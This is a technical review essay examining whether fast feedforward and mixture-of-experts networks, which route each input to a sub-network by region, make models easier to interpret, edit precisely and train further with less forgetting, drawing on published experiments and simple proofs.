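# Are neural networks divided by input region easier to inspect, edit and keep from forgetting?

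## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Some neural networks contain many small sub-networks and send each input through only one or a few of them. Engineers build them this way mainly to save computation, because the network can have a great many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while using only a small share of them for any single input. In *Fast Feedforward Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2023) described a design in which each sub-network handles its own region of the possible inputs. They suggested that people could also use these regions to interpret a model, to edit it precisely, and to train it further with less forgetting and less stored data.

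### Dense layers and mixture-of-experts layers

A neuron in an artificial network is a small function. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Most large language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. It changes from layer to layer: attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and feedforward layers process each token's vector separately. A feedforward layer computes

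F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here x is the hidden state, and the sum runs over the layer's hidden neurons. Neuron j has input weights wⱼ and offset bⱼ, σ is the nonlinear function, and vⱼ is the vector that neuron j adds to the output in proportion to its activity. In BERT-base, a language model from 2018, x has 768 numbers and each feedforward layer has 3,072 neurons, so each layer has about 4.7 million weights.

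Training computes the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from their targets, and then makes a parameter update, a small change to the parameters meant to lower the loss. A dense model uses all its parameters for every input, so an update made for one example can change parameters used for every other example.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some or all of its feedforward layers with sets of smaller ones, the experts E₁ to Eₙ, and adds a router that chooses among them. The output of an MoE layer is

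y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts i

where gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to expert i. In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced, the router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, keeps the k highest scores, and turns those into weights that add up to one. This is top-k routing. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and k is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no work at all for that token. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) lists the settings of three recent models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts and uses 8 per token, GPT-OSS-20B has 32 and uses 4, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 and uses 8, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

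An expert's region is the set of layer inputs that the router sends to it. The regions do not overlap if each input goes to a single expert. When the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each input, the regions overlap a great deal, because every input an expert receives also goes to seven others.

Without load balancing, routers tend to send most inputs to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues found that this imbalance reinforces itself, since the experts used most get more training and the router then selects them even more often. To balance the load, they summed the weights the router gave each expert over a batch of training examples and added a penalty proportional to the squared coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of these totals. A second penalty evened out the number of examples per expert. According to Mu and Lin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*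 (2025), a good router should send similar inputs to the same experts and spread inputs evenly across experts. These aims can conflict. If a tenth of the training text is computer code and each of four experts must take a quarter of the tokens, an expert that takes all the code must also take a good deal of other text.

### From interference to scale

The design began as a remedy for interference between subtasks. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from the problem that a single network trained on different subtasks on different occasions learns slowly and generalizes poorly. Their system had several expert networks and a gating network, the forerunner of the router. When the output for a case was wrong, training changed mainly the gating network and the experts responsible for that case. They called the experts "local" because each expert's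 weights are decoupled from the others' and because each expert will often serve only a small region of the input space. Editing and avoiding forgetting depend on the decoupling, while inspection depends on the small regions, which Jacobs and colleagues expected in many cases but did not guarantee.

They also saw that decoupling the experts depends on how the error is measured. Earlier systems blended the experts' outputs and compared the blend with the target. Each expert then had to correct the error the others left, so a change in one changed what all the others had to learn. Jacobs and colleagues instead scored each expert's whole output separately against the target and weighted the scores by the gating network's probabilities. Modern MoE layers have gone back to blending outputs, and their loss depends on the weighted sum y given above. The experts that run together on a token are therefore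 coupled in the way the 1991 design tried to avoid.

Their small test used four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each sound reduced to its first two resonance frequencies. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size took 2,200 to 2,400. All of them were 90% accurate on new speakers. In every run only two or three experts stayed in use, and they divided the task sensibly, with different experts handling different pairs of easily confused vowels.

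Jordan and Jacobs (1991) extended the scheme to a tree that splits the input space into nested regions. The later version, in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), had soft boundaries, so that near a boundary the experts on both sides contribute to the output. They chose soft boundaries because a hard cut leaves each expert with less data and so with noisier estimates. On data from a simulated robot arm, sixteen linear experts came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network (a relative error of 0.10 against 0.09) in 35 passes through the data, where the ordinary network took 5,500. Jordan and Jacobs also remarked that the tree lends itself to graphical investigation, an early form of the interpretability claim. They plotted how decisively each node split the data and how the error fell at deeper levels of the tree, but neither plot shows which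 movements of the arm belong to which region.

By 2017 the aim had changed. Shazeer and colleagues wanted more parameters for the same computation, so they placed MoE layers with up to thousands of experts inside language and translation models, the largest with 137 billion parameters. With computation held roughly constant, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than one whose four experts were always active. They observed that experts tended to specialize by syntax and meaning, although the design didn't require this.

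### The claim of 2023

Belcak and Wattenhofer also wanted speed. Their fast feedforward layer replaces the router with a binary tree of learned decisions that sends each input to one small sub-network, called a leaf. They reported speedups of up to 220 times over ordinary feedforward layers. They made the wider claim briefly, in two places in the paper. In the introduction they wrote that the learned regions, "as a byproduct", could serve "for interpretability, surgical model editing, catastrophic forgetting mitigation, reduction of replay data budget, etc..." Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Replay, the usual countermeasure, mixes stored old examples into the new training.

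Belcak and Wattenhofer gave their reason in the section on related work. They wrote that their network had an advantage over all the earlier work they had discussed, including MoE models, because the parts of the network in use correspond directly to "algebraically identifiable regions of the input space". They said one could exploit this by dividing the training data in the same way as the inputs, but they did not spell out a procedure. A natural reading is that someone who changes one leaf would need to replay only the old examples that fall in that leaf's region.

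Their experiments all measured speed or accuracy at classifying images. They never asked people to interpret a region, and never edited a leaf or trained a finished network on new data. Their next paper, *Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2023), did not address the claim either. It presents a version of BERT that uses 12 of the 4,095 neurons in each feedforward layer, and reports its speed and its scores on language tasks. So the claim is a conjecture with a plausible reason behind it, and most of the evidence has to come from other people's work on other designs, especially MoE models.

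Evidence from MoE models is relevant to the 2023 claim, although Belcak and Wattenhofer contrasted their tree, which divides the input space, with MoE routers, which they described as voting noisily on the best expert. The noise is there to help training, and a router that compares scores without it also divides the input space along exact boundaries. The overlap between experts' regions is a more serious difference, and it makes MoE models a harder case.

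### Two meanings of "identifiable"

A region can be identifiable in the sense that someone can write it as inequalities on the layer's input. In the simplest fast feedforward layer, each decision in the tree tests whether w · x + b is at least zero, and a leaf's region is the set of inputs whose test results lead to that leaf. With an MoE router, expert i runs on an input when fewer than k other experts have a higher score. A computer can check such conditions exactly. This kind of identifiability is easy to achieve, because any network with this structure has it, however well or badly training has placed the boundaries. In some of their runs, Belcak and Wattenhofer froze the tree at its starting values, and its regions were as identifiable in this sense as learned ones.

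The other sense is that a person can recognize what the inputs in a region have in common, such as being French or being verbs. Both senses held in the 1991 vowel experiment. Each input consisted of two frequencies, so a person could draw the boundaries on paper and see which vowels lay on which side.

Inside a transformer the two senses differ, because the layer's input is a hidden state, not text. The boundary is an inequality over hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers. Those numbers depend on the token, its context and the computation in earlier layers, so the word "bank" can fall in one region in a sentence about rivers and in another in a sentence about loans. Nobody can tell from the inequality alone which sentences put the word in which region.

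Different benefits need different kinds of region. Inspection needs the recognizable kind. The algebraic kind may be enough for replay, since one can run the old examples through the network and record where they go without understanding why. Editing is in between. Finding the part that handles a given sentence takes no insight, but a correction there will carry over to a reworded sentence only if the rewording reaches the same part or the editor changes the other parts too.

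### Turning the claim into tests

For inspection, the test is whether a person can predict when a part is used and what it does. Someone reads a sample of the tokens that reach an expert, writes a description, and then uses it to predict which tokens in fresh text will reach that expert. Raw accuracy is a poor score because, in a balanced layer that uses 8 of 128 experts, each expert receives about 6% of tokens, so a person who always answers "not used" is right about 94% of the time. The score should reflect how many of the expert's tokens the description catches and how many other tokens it wrongly includes. Knowing which tokens an expert receives is also not enough to tell what it computes, since two experts could receive different languages and do the same thing to them. Testing a description of what an expert computes means using it to predict how the output will change when someone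 removes or alters the expert. Because people can also describe single neurons in dense models, showing that divided networks are *easier* to inspect requires a comparison with a dense model of similar ability.

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer on a chosen fact by altering or adding a few parameters, and it already has standard measures. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of editing a model to answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Reliability, or efficacy, is the share of edits after which the model gives the target answer. Generalization is the share of edits that still work when the question is reworded, for example as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Locality, or specificity, measures whether the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as what year a clock tower in London was built, stay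 the same. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on an editing method, defines locality as the share of output tokens on unrelated questions that are identical before and after the edit.

High scores on these measures can mislead. Yang and colleagues found that editing methods with reported success of about 96% corrected only 38.5% of a model's errors on average under realistic questioning. Much of the gap arose because the older tests fed the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it produced the later ones, and cut its output off at the correct length. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10%. Many locality tests compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer. But in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that on one common test set, an unedited Llama 3 model agreed with the reference only about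 a third of the time. On the remaining questions it still matched 37.6% of the reference tokens, partly because the wording of the answers was predictable. They argue for instead measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change between the original and edited versions.

The method of combining the three scores also matters. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* uses their ordinary mean, while *HoReN* uses their geometric mean. An edit that succeeds perfectly and carries over to every rewording, but ruins all other answers, gets 67% with the ordinary mean and zero with the geometric mean.

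When an editor changes one expert in a network divided into regions, the informative unrelated questions are those whose tokens pass through that expert. Questions whose tokens never reach it keep their answers by construction, so counting them proves little. Liu and colleagues describe one suitable kind of question, in which the tester asks about someone else at the same institution after an edit to where one person works.

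Forgetting is the simplest to measure, as the rise in loss on old data during new training. For example, *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) trained a modular network and a dense one on data from eight functions, then continued training on one function alone and periodically measured the loss on the other seven. The dense network's loss rose, while the modular network's hardly changed. Such a comparison should also report how well each network learned the new material, because a network can avoid forgetting by failing to learn. It also helps to include a dense network in which training can change only an equally small, randomly chosen set of parameters. Otherwise, a benefit of changing fewer parameters could be mistaken for a benefit of dividing the network by region.

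Testing the replay claim also requires measuring how much old data a trainer must mix in to keep the rise in loss below a fixed limit. Storage limits how much is available. *Lifelong Compositional Feature Replays Beat Image Replays in Stream*, a paper on learning from video, notes that keeping all or most old images for replay is often impractical. In the best case for a divided network, the new data would reach only one leaf. If the old data were spread evenly over 32 leaves, a trainer who updated that leaf alone would need to draw on about a thirty-second of the old examples. If the new data reached all 32 leaves, sorting the old examples by region would not rule any of them out.

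## How a fast feedforward layer divides its inputs, and what has been measured

### From input to leaf

A fast feedforward layer with 32 leaves sorts its inputs with a binary tree five levels deep. In general, a tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, with 2^d − 1 decision nodes above them. Belcak and Wattenhofer allowed each node to be a small network, but one neuron per node was enough in all their experiments. That neuron turns the layer's input x into a score between 0 and 1,

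cⱼ(x) = sigmoid(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the node's weights and offset, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each leaf is a small feedforward network with its own hidden neurons.

During training, the layer runs all its leaves and blends their outputs. Node j passes the share cⱼ(x) to its right branch and the rest, 1 − cⱼ(x), to its left branch. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and these weights add up to 1. After training, each node sends the input right if cⱼ(x) is at least 1/2 and left otherwise, and the layer runs only the leaf the input reaches. With five levels and 32 neurons per leaf, the layer has 1,055 neurons and uses 37 of them for each input.

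For example, a tree of depth 2 might take pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) as inputs, with a score of sigmoid(4x₁) at the root and sigmoid(4x₂) at the root's right child. For the input (1, −0.5), the root's score is sigmoid(4), or about 0.982, so the two leaves on the left share a weight of 0.018. The right child's score is sigmoid(−2), or about 0.119. Of the two leaves below it, the right one gets a weight of 0.982 × 0.119 ≈ 0.117, and the left one gets 0.982 × 0.881 ≈ 0.865. In training, all four leaves contribute to the output. In use, the input goes right at the root and left at the next node, and the output comes entirely from the leaf that had a weight of 0.865.

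A score of at least 1/2 means that wⱼ · x + bⱼ is at least zero, so each decision splits the input space along a flat boundary into two half-spaces. An input reaches a leaf only if it falls on the required side of all d boundaries on the path, so the leaf's region is the intersection of d half-spaces. In the example, the region is the quarter of the plane where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ < 0. The leaves' regions cover the whole input space and never overlap.

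The regions are also convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. If inputs of one kind form two clusters with inputs of another kind between them, any single region that holds both clusters must also hold the inputs between them.

Inputs in the same region also need not be close together. A path with 11 decisions tests BERT-base's 768-number hidden states along at most 11 directions. Moving a hidden state any distance along the other 757 directions does not change its leaf, so two inputs that reach the same leaf may have little in common beyond the results of those tests.

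### Hardening

The soft blend and the hard choice give different outputs unless the scores are close to 0 or 1. If the chosen leaf in the example outputs 10 and the others output 0, the layer produces 8.65 in training and 10 in use. Belcak and Wattenhofer call it hardening when the scores move toward 0 or 1 during training. The boundaries can stay in place while this happens. If the two nodes in the example multiplied their inputs by 16 instead of 4, the boundaries would still lie at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, but the chosen leaf's weight would rise from 0.865 to 0.9997.

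They measured how undecided a node is by the entropy of its score,

H(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

which is zero for a score of 0 or 1 and largest for a score of 1/2. To encourage hardening, they added the entropies of all nodes on all inputs in the batch to the training loss, multiplied by a constant h. Rounding a node's score did little harm, they found, when its entropy was below 0.10. With natural logarithms, the root in the example has an entropy of 0.09 and its right child 0.37, so rounding would be safe at the root but not yet at the child.

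Hardening often happened without the extra term. It was less reliable in a small vision transformer (a transformer that processes images in patches), where the entropy stopped falling in the second layer and began to rise again in the first. Belcak and Wattenhofer interpreted this as a sign that the layers needed more capacity.

Until the scores harden, training on one input can change more than one leaf. In the example, an input in the lower right quarter also changes the leaf for the upper right quarter, because that leaf has a weight of 0.117 in the blend. Training a finished layer on new data with the soft blend would have the same effect if its boundaries were still soft.

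### The cost of more regions

The 2023 experiments compared fast feedforward layers with dense layers that had as many neurons as all the leaves combined. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained each configuration ten times on three sets of small images and reported the best run. With 16 leaves of eight neurons each, the fast feedforward layer reached a test accuracy of 94.9% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 92.1% on USPS (also digits) and 86.1% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). The dense layer reached 98.1%, 94.2% and 89.6%. Dividing the same 128 neurons into 128 leaves of one neuron each lowered the fast feedforward layer's accuracy to 92.0% on MNIST, 77.8% on USPS and 77.7% on FashionMNIST.

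Smaller leaves can represent less, which accounts for some of the loss. Belcak and Wattenhofer described a second cause, overfragmentation, in which the layer learns so many hard boundaries that each leaf's piece of the problem becomes too narrow. On USPS, a layer with 16 single-neuron leaves learned 83.4% of its training images, while one with 32 such leaves learned only 77.3%, despite having twice as many neurons.

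Overfragmentation can harm training by leaving each leaf too few examples per batch. Training computes each parameter update from a batch of examples, and once the boundaries have hardened, a leaf learns almost only from the examples in its own region. With batches of 256 images and 128 leaves, each leaf had two images per batch on average. Updates from so few examples are erratic, and accuracy falls even on the training images. Larger batches and smaller learning rates help.

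Hard boundaries between regions can also cause localized overfitting. A leaf no longer learns from neighboring regions, so it may fit the peculiarities of its own training examples and do badly on new inputs in the same region. The test on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, shows this pattern. Every leaf had 32 neurons, so a wider layer had more regions.

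| Neurons in all leaves | Leaves | Test accuracy, dense layer | Test accuracy, fast feedforward layer | Training accuracy, fast feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 49.3% | 45.9% | 85.8% |
| 128 | 4 | 51.5% | 45.5% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 8 | 52.0% | 44.4% | 91.2% |
| 512 | 16 | 52.4% | 43.7% | 96.2% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 53.0% | 41.3% | 96.0% |

With greater width, the dense layer became more accurate on new images, while the fast feedforward layer became less accurate on them even as it learned more of its training images. Belcak and Wattenhofer attributed this to localized overfitting. Shrinking batches are an unlikely explanation here, because each batch had 4,096 images, or an average of 128 per leaf in the widest layer. A 2017-style MoE layer running two experts of 16 neurons each did worse than both, with 29.4% to 35.2% accuracy on new images, which Belcak and Wattenhofer attributed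 mainly to noise in its router.

They suggested a remedy for localized overfitting but did not apply it in this test. During training, a node would occasionally swap the shares of its two branches at random, so that leaves also learn from examples in neighboring regions. This would make the leaves less distinctive, because some of each leaf's weights would come from training on inputs it never handles in use. Someone inspecting a leaf could not assume that everything in it served its own region.

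Accuracy fell less inside a deeper network. In a four-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 84.7% with dense feedforward layers, 83.6% with four leaves per layer and 79.8% with 128 single-neuron leaves. The published results give one accuracy per leaf size and do not separate the runs with frozen trees, so they do not show how much learning the boundaries helped.

Belcak and Wattenhofer advised readers who want the regions rather than the speed to choose the depth by the number of regions they want. They recommended leaves that together have at least as many neurons as the dense layer they replace, and warned that deep trees may need active measures against overfragmentation. Someone who wants finer regions for editing or replay therefore has to weigh them against accuracy on new inputs.

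Nobody seems to have published the tests of interpretation, editing and replay that the 2023 paper left out. Later work has measured accuracy, speed and how evenly the inputs spread over the tree, and has changed the design in ways that are relevant to the claim.

### Parts that serve every input

Charalampopoulos, Chatzis and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fast Feed Forward Networks with Load Balancing and a Master Leaf*, found that training often gave very different results from one run to the next, and that some subtrees received far more inputs than others. They borrowed two devices from MoE models. One is a load-balancing term in the loss,

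2^d Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of inputs that go to leaf i and Pᵢ is the leaf's average weight in the soft blend. The term equals 1 when the inputs spread evenly and 2^d when they all go to one leaf with full weight. They used it in the first half of training and then switched it off while they hardened the tree.

On FashionMNIST, a balanced network with 16 single-neuron leaves reached 92.7% training accuracy, compared with 79.7% reported in 2023 for an unbalanced one. Test accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.3%, so most of the gain did not carry over to new images. The comparison is rough, because Charalampopoulos and colleagues took the older figures from the 2023 paper, which used a different training algorithm. When they trained their own unbalanced networks for comparison, with leaves of 16 to 64 neurons, balancing raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

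Their other device is a master leaf, a small network that runs on every input. The layer's output becomes

y = k L(x) + (1 − k) M(x)

where L is the leaf that the tree chooses, M is the master leaf, and k is a learned number between 0 and 1. On MNIST, with 16 neurons in the ordinary leaves and eight in the master leaf, balancing and the master leaf together gave test accuracies of 93.8% to 94.8%, depending on leaf size. The 2023 layers had reached 89.9% to 93.1%. Some improvement is to be expected from the extra neurons alone, since a layer with single-neuron leaves now applies nine leaf neurons to each input instead of one.

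With a master leaf, the tree still divides the input space the same way, but the chosen leaf no longer determines the output in its region by itself. Reading that leaf therefore shows only part of what the layer does there. Editing it still affects only its own region, but editing the master leaf can affect every input. The shared expert in some MoE models has the same effect.

Belcak and Wattenhofer had already moved away from private leaves in their version of BERT. They removed the difference between nodes and leaves, so every neuron on the path both helps choose the next step and adds to the output. In the version with a single tree of depth 11, 12 neurons are active for each token. The first contributes to the output for every token, the second only for tokens on one side of the first boundary, and each later one for a smaller region. Only the last neuron is limited to one of the 2,048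 final regions.

This version scored fairly close to a dense model trained in the same way, averaging 77.3 against 79.9 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Much of the gap came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where it scored 37.1 against the dense model's 48.4. Without that task, the averages were 82.3 and 83.8. These results suggest that a language model can work with very few active neurons per token, but they do not show whether the tokens in a region have anything in common.

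### Several trees at once

The BERT paper also introduced layers with several trees side by side, which add up their outputs. Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale*, used this design in larger models that generate text. Their layer computes

y = b + Σ GELU(zⱼ(x)) vⱼ, summed over the nodes on the chosen path in every tree

where zⱼ(x) = wⱼ · x + bⱼ is the node's raw score, whose sign again decides the branch, vⱼ is its output vector, and GELU is a common nonlinear function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

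These layers also make hard choices during training, so they need no hardening. But no gradient passes through the choice to the weights. A boundary moves only because the weights that set it also produce part of the output, or because earlier layers change x. Training therefore can't directly adjust a boundary to make it more useful, whereas it could with the soft blend of 2023.

Models with 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on the same text, had a perplexity of 23.8 with dense layers and 25.9, 27.7 and 29.4 with trees of depth 3, 5 and 7. MoE models that left a similar share of their neurons unused did about as well as the trees, with 25.8, 26.7 and 29.3. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on held-out text from the same collection was 15.8 for the dense model, 16.6 with trees of depth 4 and 17.6 with depth 6. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 17.2, 18.1 and 20.0. Sedghi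 and colleagues describe the gaps as typically within 10%, which is true at depth 4, but at depth 6 they are 11% and 16%. Average accuracy on seven tests of commonsense reasoning and reading was 43.1% for the dense model, 43.0% at depth 4 and 40.6% at depth 6.

The layers can thus work in language models of moderate size, with some loss of quality. For models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, Sedghi and colleagues report only how training progressed on a reduced set of text. In those runs, models with trees of depth 4 stayed close to the dense models.

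When a layer has several trees in parallel, a region can be defined in more than one way. One of Belcak and Wattenhofer's BERT versions had 32 trees of depth 6 in each layer. Each tree has 64 paths, and every token takes one path in each tree. If a part is a single path, its region is large, and 31 other paths also contribute to the output for every token in it. If a part is instead the full set of paths that a token takes, there are 2^192 conceivable combinations, so two tokens may seldom share exactly the same one, and different combinations can still have many neurons in common. Neither definition matches the 2023 design, in which one leaf alone produced the output for each region.

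### Lopsided trees

Sedghi and colleagues also counted how often inputs took each path. Without load balancing, more than half of the inputs took one path and over 15% took another. The same imbalance appeared across model sizes, tree depths and datasets. The share of leaves that received no inputs was 1% in trees of depth 3, 5% at depth 5 and 20% at depth 7.

They traced the imbalance to the GELU function. Its slope is close to 1 for positive scores and much smaller for negative ones, so training changes a node's weights more when the score is positive. In their analysis, this difference makes the node's average score drift in one direction, and more and more inputs take the same branch. If they are right, the largest region is large partly because of the activation function, so there is less reason to expect its inputs to be of one recognizable kind.

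Uneven use of paths also weakens the case for sorting old examples by region. Suppose a tree sends 50% of inputs down one path and 15% down another. Two inputs picked at random then take the same path at least 27% of the time (0.5² + 0.15²), compared with 3% in a tree that spreads inputs evenly over 32 leaves. If a layer had 32 such trees that chose independently of one another, almost any two inputs would share a path in at least one tree. A trainer who replayed every old example that shares a path with the new data would then replay almost all of them. Even with evenly used trees, two inputs would share a path in at least one of 32 trees of depth 6 about 40% of the time, so the trainer could still leave out fewer old examples than with a single tree.

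Sedghi and colleagues made the trees more balanced by applying GELU once, after summing all the nodes' contributions. Perplexity worsened from 25.9 to 29.7 at depth 3 and from 29.4 to 30.2 at depth 7, and they concluded that balance may not be ideal. But the change also made each path's contribution a linear function of the input, which limits what the layer can compute, so the comparison doesn't show that balance itself raised perplexity.

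They then removed the least-used nodes from the trained models with 125 million parameters. At depth 7 they could remove up to 40% of the nodes without a significant drop in performance, but they could remove fewer from shallower trees and from the more balanced version. This helps make models smaller, but it is weak evidence that paths specialize, because a node that few inputs reach has little effect on the average result, whatever it computes. A better test would remove a heavily used path and compare the damage on the inputs that take it with the damage on other inputs.

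The closest thing to a test of inspection is a small demonstration in the same paper. Sedghi and colleagues trained a layer to classify points in a plane by the color of the checkerboard square they fall in. Because the input is only two numbers, they could draw every boundary on the board. A second picture groups the points by the set of paths they take and shows that different groups occupy different places in the layer's representation. A tree with fixed weights always sends the same point down the same paths, so an untrained layer would show that consistency too. Sedghi and colleagues did not measure how many regions lie within squares of one color or whether a person shown a region could predict the layer's answer there, either of which would be more informative.

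## What the mathematics guarantees, and under which conditions

### Why separate parts do not interfere

The claim that a change to one leaf leaves the other regions alone has a short proof. Suppose a network has parts E₁ to Eₙ, each with its own parameters θ₁ to θₙ, and a fixed rule r that sends each input x to a single part. Its output is

f(x) = Eᵢ(x; θᵢ), where i = r(x)

Changing θ₃ does not affect the output for an input that goes to part 7, because that output is E₇(x; θ₇), which does not depend on θ₃. Training on examples from region 3 changes only θ₃, because the loss on those examples does not depend on any other part's parameters. An update on data from one region therefore cannot change any output outside that region, however large the update is or however often it is repeated.

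The proof holds only if each input uses one part, routing is hard and fixed, and nothing outside the parts is trained. The training software must also leave unused parts unchanged. Many trainers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, and momentum, which continues earlier changes for a while. Both can alter a part that receives no data.

Jacobs and colleagues already made this argument in words, with the gating network as the exception. They also noted that experts are indirectly linked, since changing one expert may lead the gating network to redistribute cases among the others.

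In a dense model, a small training step on an input x′ changes the output for another input x by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η e ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where η is the step size, e is the error on x′, and ∇f lists how strongly the output depends on each parameter. For two inputs in different regions of the divided network, no parameter matters to both, so the product is zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) relates forgetting to overlaps of this kind between whole tasks. Seen this way, a dense network can also avoid forgetting if its gradients for old and new data happen to be perpendicular. But that analysis assumes a network with a great many spare parameters, and it does not account for changes in the overlaps during training. The proof for separate parts needs neither assumption.

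### Which old examples need rehearsing

If new data falls in only some regions, the network's outputs for old examples in the other regions don't change. Only old examples in the updated regions can get worse outputs, so only they need rehearsing. For example, if a trainer has stored 16,000 old examples spread evenly over 16 regions, and new data falls in two of them, the trainer needs to rehearse at most the 2,000 examples in those two regions.

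This reduces rehearsal but not necessarily storage, because a trainer who can't predict which two regions the next data will fall in has to keep all 16,000 examples. If a few new examples fall in a third region, the trainer must either discard them or rehearse another 1,000 old ones.

The proof also doesn't show that 2,000 examples are enough to prevent forgetting in the two updated regions. Each part is much smaller than the whole network and may lack the capacity to fit both the old and the new data.

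### Soft blends, moving boundaries and shared layers

In a soft blend, each part's update is proportional to its weight. Belcak and Wattenhofer give shares of 49% and 51% as an example of an indecisive node, and 3% and 97% as an example of a decisive one. In a tree with one indecisive node and two similar leaves, a new example on the right side updates the left leaf 96% as strongly as the right leaf, so the division gives the left leaf almost no protection. With a decisive node, the figure is 3%. Even such small updates can add up if all the new data comes from the right, because no examples from the left correct them. A trainer can prevent these updates by using hard choices during further training.

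The boundaries between regions must also stay fixed. In a fast feedforward layer, training normally updates the nodes as well as the leaves, and every input passes through the root. Suppose the root sends inputs right when 4x₁ + b is at least zero, and new training lowers the offset b from 0 to −0.2. The boundary moves from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 0.05. Old inputs between these values now go left, to leaves that have had little training on them. The layer's output for these inputs changes by the full difference between the old leaf's output and the new one's, even though the boundary hardly moved.

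All inputs to an MoE model also share its router. *MoB* (2025) describes how training on a second task changes the router's weights and so makes its choices for the first task worse, which it calls "gater forgetting". *SAME* (2026), which covers further training of models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, isolates this effect by freezing the experts and the hidden states for the first task. Accuracy on that task still fell by up to 2.1% as the router learned later tasks, although the overlap with the original routing fell only from 0.933 to 0.927.

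Adding an expert can also move the boundaries, even if the existing router weights don't change, because the new expert takes over every input for which it has the highest score. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) is about this kind of router drift, which it says earlier methods mostly did not address.

A change in the mix of inputs can have a similar effect while the router is training. Schaal and Atkeson, in *From Isolation to Cooperation*, pointed out that some systems of experts build in an assumption about the share of the data each expert will receive. When the mix changes, all the experts shift their regions to restore those shares. Load balancing creates the same pressure, since new data that belongs in one region will overload that region's expert.

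To fix this, they stopped experts from competing for data. Each expert had a fixed center and learned the extent of its own region, and the system added an expert wherever none was active enough. They trained it to fit a function of two variables on overlapping stripes of data, one after another. The final mean squared error was 0.003, compared with 0.0025 after training on all the data together. The outputs were still soft blends, so the proof above does not strictly apply, but each expert's influence faded quickly with distance from its center.

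Layers shared by all inputs are another problem. If training changes the layers before a router, it also changes the hidden states of old inputs. Those states may then cross a boundary, or reach the same expert in a form it has not learned to handle. Changes to shared layers after the router alter the output directly.

Freezing all the shared layers restores a guarantee, but for whole texts instead of single tokens. When a token passes through an edited expert, it gets a new hidden state, and the attention layers above carry the difference to later tokens that never reached that expert. A text's output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if none of its tokens passes through an edited expert in any layer. The first layer then computes the same as before, so the second receives the same inputs, and so on to the output. If an expert receives one token in 16 and tokens are routed independently,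 a text of 100 tokens has a (15/16)¹⁰⁰ chance of avoiding it, or about 0.16%.

### Several experts per token

When each token uses several experts, two tokens are isolated from each other only if they have no expert in common. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and picks 8 for each token, uniformly and independently. Once the first token has its 8 experts, the second must find all of its own among the other 56. The probability that it does so is

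(56/64) × (55/63) × … × (49/57) ≈ 0.32

The two tokens therefore share at least one expert with probability about 0.68. In a model with 16 such layers that route independently, the probability that they share no expert in any layer is 0.32¹⁶, or roughly one in 80 million. With one expert per token instead of 8, they would share an expert in a given layer 1.6% of the time, and in at least one of the 16 layers 22% of the time. A shared expert, which processes every token, makes any two tokens overlap, so a trainer who wants isolation has to freeze it.

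Each expert has a 7/8 chance of not being used for a given token, so its chance of not being used for any of 100 tokens is about 1.6 in a million. Under these assumptions, a single paragraph of new text would almost certainly update all 64 experts in a layer, and no old example would be safe from forgetting.

Real routers choose experts using scores that vary smoothly with the hidden state, not at random, so similar tokens tend to get the same experts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* that, for a router with added noise, inputs with similar scores have similar chances of reaching each expert. Choices in successive layers are also related, since tokens that are similar in one layer are often still similar in the next. Multiplying the probabilities for 16 layers therefore overstates the chance of an overlap between dissimilar tokens.

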